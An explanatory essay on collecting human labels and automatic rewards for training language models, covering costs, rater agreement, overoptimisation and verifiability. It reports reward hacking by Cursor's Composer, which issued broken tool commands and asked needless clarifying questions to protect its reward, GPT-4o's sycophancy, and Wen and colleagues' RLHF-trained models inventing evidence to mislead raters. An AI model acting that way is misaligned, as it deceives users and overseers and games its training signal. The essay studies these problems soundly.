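Weekly batches are possible only if raters can start soon after reading the instructions. Content moderation, where reviewers decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, takes much longer to set up. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual process at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to define the standard, then train expert reviewers, which typically takes a couple of months. The trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and these often need several rounds of review and correction, each adding several weeks.

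Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold. For example, 3,000 labels would take 22 weeks, or about five months, with 9 weeks of training, 10 weeks of labelling at 300 labels a week and one three-week round of corrections.

Unlike comparisons, these labels don't become outdated when the model changes, because whether a post breaks a rule doesn't depend on the model. But platforms revise their rules, so a set of labels that took five months to collect may be partly wrong by the time it is complete.

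Training on fewer labels can avoid the delay. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models trained only by reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. Since policy makers write a few hundred labels at the start anyway, a team could begin training on those while reviewers are still learning the job.

### Feedback from people using the product

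A company with a popular product gets human judgements much faster. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

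In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training thus pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

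Cursor has to collect data quickly because its algorithm needs suggestions from the exact version of the model it is about to update. After each update, the company has to release the new version to users and collect new data. Even at this speed, 10,400 steps would take about two years (calculated).

By March 2026, Cursor was training Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a full cycle takes about five hours, including tests that can stop the release of a bad version. In a controlled trial with users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but a company can repeat the cycle several times a day.

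The reward also had loopholes. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model could avoid a penalty on a hard task by issuing a broken command, and training made such commands more common. Part of the reward also depended on Composer's edits, so the model began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting edits that might lower its reward. Engineers noticed the second problem while monitoring the product and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such loopholes are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. That may be true, but those users work with the faulty version until it is fixed.

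User feedback will arrive more slowly as models take on longer work. Composer's users now respond to most edits within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to check on a task every few hours or less often. Each judgement will then cover a complete piece of work, which should make it more informative.

Some faults are hard to see in users' reactions because users like them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.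 Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift stronger. The account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that user trial included thumbs ratings, so it relied partly on the same signal as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

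In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be a better guide, but it takes longer to observe, so OpenAI would lose some of the speed that makes user feedback attractive.

A developer who relies on fast feedback from users gives up control over what people judge and by what standard. Developers can tell paid raters to ignore flattery or check the facts, and can choose which outputs they see. Users follow no instructions, and a thumbs-up could mean that an answer was correct or just pleasant. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they kept trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward. They tested five signals, including emoji reactions and written comments, but used only two to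 help select outputs for fine-tuning: a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

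## How reliable human labels are and how much training they can support

Unlike users of a product, paid annotators follow instructions, but they still disagree with one another on a quarter to a third of comparisons. Much of this disagreement is random error, which can average out when a reward model is trained on many labels. Errors that most annotators share are a bigger problem, because the reward model learns them and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that exploit them.

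### How often raters agree

The labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI had screened them for their ability to spot harmful outputs. A separate group, hired through the same vendors but not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not raise agreement. In earlier work on summaries, even researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

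Agreement also depends on the task. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, four people compared each pair of outputs. All had at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. Agreement between each rater and the others averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

Some newer datasets report much higher agreement, usually as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

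kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For an evenly balanced two-way choice, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements about the strength of a preference more than small ones, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

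Most of the difference probably comes from filtering. NVIDIA paid for three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used the same method on an earlier dataset and also reported the kappa before filtering, 0.489. Filtering raised it to 0.843, and removing ties raised it to 0.878. Part of this increase is automatic, because even if five people chose between two outputs by tossing coins, at least three of them would always match. The unfiltered kappa is therefore a better guide to how far a developer can trust one new label.

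Filtering also raises the cost of each usable label. In the earlier dataset, it removed 10% of the tasks for large disagreements and then 22% of the rest for ties, leaving about 70%. Using the same assumptions as before (one minute per comparison, a $20 hourly wage and a 1.37 markup), a usable label would cost about $2.00 with three raters or $3.30 with five (our calculation).

Reviewing annotators' work is another way to raise agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor had at least two people review every annotation, in addition to automated checks. Agreement on the helpfulness rating, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706.

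### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose one of two outputs really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 and solving gives p = 0.84, so each rater is right 84% of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.93

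The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

| Agreement between two raters | One rater is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 87% |
| 67% | 79% | 89% | 94% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

Having three raters label each pair costs three times as much as having one, and for training data the money may be better spent on labeling more pairs. In information theory, a perfectly reliable two-way label provides 1 bit of information. A label that is right 84% of the time provides about 0.36 bits, and a majority label from three such raters, which is right 93% of the time, provides about 0.64. For the same price, single labels on three different pairs provide about 1.09 bits in total. This calculation favors spreading training labels over more pairs and saving majority votes for test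 sets, where each label has to be right.

Some evidence also supports paying for quality in training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites earlier tests of Llama-3-70B reward models on difficult chat comparisons. Those trained on three older datasets, including Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, scored at most 60% (guessing gives 50%). The one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. But the datasets also differed in which models wrote the outputs, so better labelling may explain only part of the gap.

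The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of pairs every rater prefers the worse output because it is longer, and that on the other 90% they err independently. They could still agree 73% of the time. A single rater would then be right 73% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 82% of the time instead of 93%. Adding more raters could not raise accuracy above 90%. A developer can't distinguish this case from the one in the table by agreement alone, so they also need some pairs with known right answers.

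### Biases that raters share

People short of time rely on shortcuts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, sounded assertive or agreed with them.

They also describe other researchers training a model against a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The model's answers became longer and worse. Length is easy to measure, and Lambert considers it, like formatting, one of the easier biases to detect and reduce in training.

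Agreement with the user is harder to catch, because few developers think to mention it in their instructions. It was one reason OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update. Lambert raises a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-author of several of the main RLHF papers, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. A different judge has less reason to favour an answer that flatters the writer's opinion. But separating the two jobs is hardly practical for long conversations, which have to continue in real time.

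The order of the responses can also affect which one annotators prefer. In the data for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favoured the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order addresses both possibilities and takes almost no effort.

Annotators from different vendors can use the same rating scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators, who judged the general, science and coding parts, often called one response clearly better, while Translated's annotators, who judged the multilingual part, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who wants to combine strength ratings from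 two vendors should first have both label some of the same pairs.

### When a model learns to convince its raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes these weaknesses worse. They chose tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the question-answering task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The team trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' outputs. 35 people recruited on the freelance site Upwork had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct.

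In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. There wasn't enough human data to train a reward model, so the team imitated human checking by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. They chose two because people in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
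|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

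The trained question-answering model was better at inventing evidence. In one case it made up statistics, and a rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Its arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

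Most raters got worse, including nine in ten of the programmers, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. The programmers also spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540). When the team trained against the true answers instead, correctness rose and the models misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

Adding raters would not have helped, because a majority vote makes an error more likely once most raters accept the wrong answer. If three people had independently judged each wrong answer in the left-hand column, then by our calculation a majority would have accepted 37% of them before training and 72% afterwards.

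How widely the result applies is less certain. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward resembles a weak set of tests more than a model of human preferences. The time limit probably also had a large effect. Reading the whole passage at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, but raters had only three, so they had to rely partly on the model's account of it. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' ability, and both would be worth testing before an expensive labelling project.

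### Disagreement about values

The accuracy figures above assume that one output really is better. That is usually true for programs and factual questions. But two careful readers may disagree about how bluntly a model should refuse a request. In that case neither has made an error, and further checking won't resolve the disagreement.

NVIDIA's filter removes pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. Wang and colleagues write that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important, and the filter does not separate the two cases. It gets rid of careless labels, but it also leaves the reward model trained on few of the questions that divide people, even though the model will have to score answers to such questions when it is used in training.

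A simple way to separate raters' mistakes from differences in preference is to show raters each other's reasons and ask them again. Someone who missed a false claim will usually change their answer, while someone who prefers a blunter style probably won't. NVIDIA's annotators already wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, so this needs little extra work.

When labelers disagree about values, it is better to keep their individual votes. If 60% of people prefer output A to output B, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their separate votes will learn to score A about 0.4 higher than B. If the developer combines the votes into one majority label, the reward model learns only that A is preferred, without the size of the majority.

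Instructions can also determine which value labelers put first when values conflict. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore label the same pair differently at the two stages without making a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

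### Overoptimisation

A reward model would be imperfect even if every label were correct, because it learns from a limited number of them. Training against it improves true quality at first, but beyond a certain point quality falls while the reward keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where this happens. Human labels would have been too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these and optimised a language model against each one, using the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

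They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, without any change to the weights. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from those of the starting model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

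KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, true reward R follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model's reward is set to 0. The values of a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much quality improves with distance, and b measures how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel the improvement.

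To find the peak for best-of-n, set the slope of R to zero:

a − 2b·d = 0, so d = a ÷ (2b) and the peak reward is a² ÷ (4b)

For reinforcement learning:

a − b·log d − b = 0, so d = exp(a ÷ b − 1) and the peak reward is b·d

Gao and colleagues give their fitted values of a and b only in graphs, so the values in this example are invented. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n selection peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147.

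| n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing among 60,000 outputs is barely better than choosing among four. Sixteen outputs give 90% of the maximum, so a cautious developer loses little by stopping early. The last row matches the range of the real experiment, in which Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

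For reinforcement learning, take a = 1 and b = 0.5. The reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, which is a KL divergence of 7.4. By d = 7.4, the gain has fallen to zero. The peak's position is very sensitive to b. Reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 20 and raises the reward there to 1.79. These distances don't carry over from one method to the other, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement. The formula also doesn't hold very close to the starting model.

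Gao and colleagues think true quality falls mainly because optimisation produces outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better in that data, so the reward model scores them higher even when they have become far too long. Random error can't explain the fall, because they show that if the reward model's score were the true score plus well-behaved random noise, strong selection would partly reward luck, but true quality would still rise.

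A penalty on KL divergence, which InstructGPT used, did not solve the problem in these experiments. It had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### How the number of comparisons moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that training reward models on more comparisons led to higher true rewards and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Their prediction error (log loss) on new comparisons was 0.686 after training on 2,000 comparisons, compared with 0.693 for guessing, and fell to 0.655 with 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 only lowered it to 0.684, so repeating comparisons helped much less than adding new ones.

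They found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, and the KL divergence a developer can safely use grows with log M. Ten times as many comparisons would then allow only about 2.3 nats more divergence, which for best-of-n selection means choosing among roughly ten times as many outputs.

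To test the formula, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

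If the formula holds, going from 600 to about 10,300 comparisons gave half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000, and the last 200,000 comparisons added only 15%. With three raters and the same timing, wage and markup as above, a comparison costs $1.37 before any discards, so 10,300 would cost about $14,000 and 300,000 about $411,000. The experiment used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A developer who spreads comparisons over many prompts may get the early gains with fewer comparisons.

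The trend held when Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with random errors in the labels. The same formula still fitted well, even though 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference. But the errors had no shared bias, and the study did not test human preferences or actual training of the language model. A developer can therefore tolerate many random mistakes, but the result doesn't show whether the same is true of the kind of error that misled Wen's raters.

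The reinforcement-learning formula also seems to apply when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias may not be enough.

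Collecting labels in rounds could move the peak further. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b·d·log k to the final reward. In the reinforcement-learning example, two rounds covering the same total distance would raise the reward from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes every new reward model is as good as the first, which probably requires about as many new comparisons each time. Gao and colleagues did not test the calculation, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

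### Deciding what to buy

A small pilot can show whether a project needs more labels, better raters or clearer instructions. The first batches of a vendor contract are good ones to run it on, since the buyer already expects to discard much of that data.

1. Choose about 300 pairs of outputs from the current model, covering each main type of task. Have three people label every pair independently, in random order, with a short reason. At $1.37 per three-rater comparison, this costs about $411.
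2. Add about 100 pairs for which an expert with no time limit has established the right answer. Include wrong outputs that are long, confident or flattering.
3. Calculate agreement for each type of task and accuracy on the expert's pairs. With 300 pairs, the overall agreement figure is reliable to within about 5 percentage points.
4. Show raters the reasons behind their disagreements and let them change their answers.
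5. Train one reward model on half of the comparisons collected so far and another on all of them, then test both on pairs that neither has seen. If there are fewer than a few thousand comparisons, wait for more before drawing conclusions from this step.

| Sign | What is needed |
|---|---|
| Raters do well on the expert's pairs, and the reward model trained on all the data clearly beats the one trained on half | More labels, on new prompts |
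| Raters agree with each other but accept the same wrong outputs | Better raters, or more time and better tools for checking |
| Raters disagree, then change their answers when they see what they missed | Review of finished work, or more careful raters |
| Raters disagree and give reasons based on different criteria | Clearer instructions |
| Raters still disagree after applying the same criteria | A decision about whose preferences the model should follow |

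If raters do well but the reward model has stopped improving, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help much. A larger reward model or comparisons of outputs from a newer version of the language model would be a better use of the money.

During training, the developer should have people compare successive versions of the model with the starting one. If the reward is still rising but people's preference for the new versions has started to fall, the developer should go back to the version people preferred most and collect new comparisons of its outputs. The developer should also replace the expert's pairs with outputs from the newly trained model, because raters who could spot the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

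## Deciding whether a tool or metric can score the task

A confident tone can mislead a human rater, but it has no effect on a unit test, which also costs far less to run. For many tasks, though, no such test exists, or the available one measures something other than quality. A developer can usually find this out before building anything, by asking four questions about the task:

1. Is there an answer on which competent people agree?
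2. Can a program recognise every acceptable form of that answer?
3. Is checking an answer much quicker than producing one?
4. Does the score separate better attempts from worse ones, or only right from wrong?

Experts first need to agree on what counts as a correct answer, because a program can only apply a standard that somebody can state. An easy test is to give two experts the same ten tasks and compare their answers before anyone writes code.

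Even when everyone agrees on the correct answer, a scoring program can mark it wrong because of how it is written. A program that checks for "1/2", for example, will reject "0.5" unless someone has planned for it. A short list of equivalent forms solves this for numbers, but not for a task like writing a cover letter, which has too many good answers to list.

The time a check takes depends on what information it needs. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that include their own check, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that a program can check only with privileged information, such as competition mathematics with an answer key. Somebody has to find each answer in the key before training starts, which rules out unsolved problems.

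Whether a pass-or-fail score is good enough depends on how often the model succeeds. GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will fail about 85% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from them. At a 25% success rate, all 16 fail about 1% of the time. Partial credit, such as the share of tests a program passes, gives the weaker model something to learn from, but it also rewards programs that don't work. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, suggests partial credit when the reward stays at zero. If the model then learns to exploit a reward with several parts, Verma makes the reward conditional on a correct answer.

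### Wei's criteria and a hard case

AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Wei lists five properties that make training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks true quality, and the score ranks solutions by how good they are.

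Running checks in parallel makes slow ones usable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 7.5 attempts a second, so a 30-second check could keep up if about 225 copies ran at the same time (7.5 × 30).

As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved them. But he also says that benchmarks that are hard to check would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence. Researchers have no comparable record for tasks that are hard to check.

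In one of Wei's own examples, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. If the essay contains 40 factual claims and a person needs two minutes for each, checking them takes 80 minutes. A search tool could look up all 40 at the same time, and the share of claims that a source supports would give a graded score. With this tool, the task seems to have most of the properties on the list, and the score is a useful check for false claims. It can't serve as the whole reward for good essays, though, because training on it would favour short, safe ones. An essay with eight obvious claims, all true, scores 100%, while a far more informative one with 38 true claims out of 40 scores 95%.

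Another of his examples is even less suited to automatic scoring. A diet of bison and broccoli can be proposed in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. A program could quickly compare the diet with official guidelines, but this would measure agreement with the guidelines and penalize a better diet that departed from them.

Wei also notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or test cases, can make checking easier but doesn't always help much. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous Dutch footballers saves some work, but a correct answer may not be on it.

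### The questions applied to nine kinds of task

| Task | Do people agree? | Can a program recognise all good answers? | Is checking much quicker? | What kind of score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer mathematics | Yes | Nearly all | Yes, with an answer key | Right or wrong |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right or wrong |
| Code with tests | Mostly | Yes, for the behaviour tested | Yes | Share of tests passed |
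| Format constraints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Share of constraints met |
| Factual claims checked by search | Mostly | Partly | For one claim, often; for an essay, no | Share of claims supported |
| Translation | Partly | No | Yes, with a reference | Graded but unreliable |
| Summarisation | Partly | No | Yes, with a reference | Graded but unreliable |
| Advice | Often not | No | No, results may take years | None that tracks the outcome |
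| Long professional work | Partly | No | Only somewhat | Experts' rankings |

Even the tasks at the top of the table leave something unchecked.

| Task | What the tool detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer mathematics | A final answer that matches the key | Bad reasoning that reached the right answer |
| Formal proof | Any step that doesn't follow | A formal statement that differs from the theorem the user meant |
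| Code with tests | Wrong behaviour on the tested inputs | Other inputs, security holes, unreadable code |
| Format constraints | Length, layout, required or banned words | Whether the content is true or useful |
| Factual claims checked by search | Claims that a source supports or contradicts | Important omissions, unreliable sources, facts that no page records |
| Translation | Words shared with a reference | Reversed meaning, good paraphrases, tone |
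| Summarisation | Words shared with a reference | False statements, poor choice of what to include |
| Advice | Required warnings, length | Whether the advice would help this person |
| Long professional work | Broken files, blank pages, wrong totals | Judgement, relevance, whether a client could use it |

A formal proof is written in a programming language designed for mathematics, so a proof checker can confirm each step. The proofs that DeepSeek left out of its training data for R1 were in ordinary prose, which has no such checker.

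Code is harder to score than it looks. A layperson would not notice a security hole in a website like Instagram or find out what happens when a million people log in, although Wei writes that any layperson could quickly verify whether such a site works properly. In a blog post on verification, Alperen Keles asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. If they wouldn't, passing the tests partly depends on who wrote them.

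### How BLEU and ROUGE work

Developers have long scored translations and summaries with metrics that count the words an output shares with a reference text. The best known are BLEU, introduced for translation in 2002, and ROUGE, introduced for summaries in 2004.

BLEU measures precision, the share of the output that also appears in the reference. It does this for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words, giving four precisions, p₁ to p₄. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. BLEU then combines the four:

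BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU's brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, which could otherwise score well by using a few safe words to get high precision. The penalty multiplies the score by 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and by e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the reference.

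ROUGE puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In an invented example, the seven-word reference is "the drug reduced deaths among older patients". One output, "the drug increased deaths among older patients", copies the reference but reverses the result. Another, "fewer elderly people died when given the medicine", is a fair paraphrase.

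The near-copy shares 6 of its 7 words with the reference, 4 of its 6 pairs, 2 of its 5 triples and 1 of its 4 sequences of four words. The paraphrase shares only "the". The scores work out as follows (arithmetic):

| | Near-copy with the wrong result | Good paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | 6/7, 4/6, 2/5, 1/4 | 1/8, 0, 0, 0 |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
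| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.86 | 0.13 |

Extra references help, since one of them may happen to use the paraphrase's words. None of them would stop the near-copy from scoring well.

The metrics are better at comparing whole systems, which is what people designed them to do. Over thousands of sentences, a better translation system's output usually shares more words with the references, and odd cases like this one partly cancel out. A metric used as a reward, however, has to rank individual attempts at the same prompt, and training will make the model do more of whatever raises the score.

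### Early experiments with ROUGE as a reward

Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a model to summarize news articles in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). Training on ROUGE alone gave a higher ROUGE score than ordinary training on reference summaries, but people found the results much harder to read. Combining the two kinds of training raised ROUGE while keeping the summaries readable, because the model still had to predict fluent human text.

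OpenAI researchers compared ROUGE with human judgement in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues. They had a model write several summaries of a Reddit post and selected the one with the highest score, either from ROUGE or from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner than selecting by the reward model, and at a lower level. When the summaries came from the team's better models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about half the time, roughly what chance would give.

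These models were much weaker than current ones, which rarely write garbled sentences, so the loss of readability may be less of a danger today. The second finding applies better to current models, because once all the candidates are fluent and roughly on topic, word overlap can't detect most of the remaining differences.

### How much real use a program could check

A developer also needs to know how many of its users' requests fall in the table's checkable rows. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has data for a rough estimate. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages into 24 categories.

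Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%, for a total of 7.6%. The combined share fell from 12% in July 2024 to around 5% a year later, possibly because programmers were moving to tools outside ChatGPT.

A more generous estimate includes requests for information, since a search tool can check many facts. These rose from 14% to 24% of messages over the same year, and adding them brings the checkable total to about 29% by mid-2025. Writing accounted for another 24% and practical guidance for about 29%. Some of the guidance can also be checked. Tutoring made up 10.2% of all messages over the whole period, and a program can mark a pupil's algebra, though it can't judge whether an explanation suited the pupil. Much less of the general how-to advice, which made up 8.5% of messages, can be checked.

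So the answer is somewhere between a twentieth and a third, and even this range rests on several assumptions:

- **The topic shows whether an answer is checkable.** Often it doesn't. Among work-related messages on technical subjects, half asked for information or advice instead of a finished product. If the same split held for all such messages, the 7.6% would fall to 3.8% (arithmetic).
- **Somebody can supply the check.** People who ask for a script rarely attach test cases.
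- **Every message counts equally.** A request for a recipe has the same weight as one for a financial model.
- **The sample resembles the developer's users.** Chatterji and colleagues left out business and education accounts, people who were not logged in, and people who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

The last assumption can change the result completely. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) links 35% of conversations on Claude.ai to computer and mathematical occupations. ChatGPT's conversations are grouped by topic instead of occupation, but the gap is too large for that difference alone to explain. The gap would probably be larger if some programming work had not moved from Claude.ai to Anthropic's interface for developers.

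Later data from ChatGPT doesn't suggest a shift towards easily checked work. The fastest-growing workplace tasks in OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) included content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval, and of these only retrieval is easy to check automatically. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a classifier for the output of each conversation. The type of output should be a better guide than the topic to whether a tool can score the task, because a conversation about a script might produce the script itself, which a program can test, or an explanation of it, which a program can't.

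A developer with its own users can avoid most of these assumptions by applying the four questions to 200 randomly chosen user prompts. If 10% of the sample is checkable, the share among all user prompts is probably between 6% and 14%, allowing for sampling error.

### Long professional work and GDPval

Much of the most valuable work is in the last row of the table. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI, measures how well models do such work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the product an expert made in response, such as a spreadsheet, legal document or slide deck.

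Patwardhan and colleagues report that the tasks take an expert 7 hours on average, but they give other figures for the 220 released tasks. Their cost analysis uses an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours), while a table of task characteristics lists 9.49 hours. A few tasks of up to 100 hours raise the average in the table, so its median of 5 hours is a better guide to a typical task. Experts estimated all of these times themselves, and other experts reviewed the estimates.

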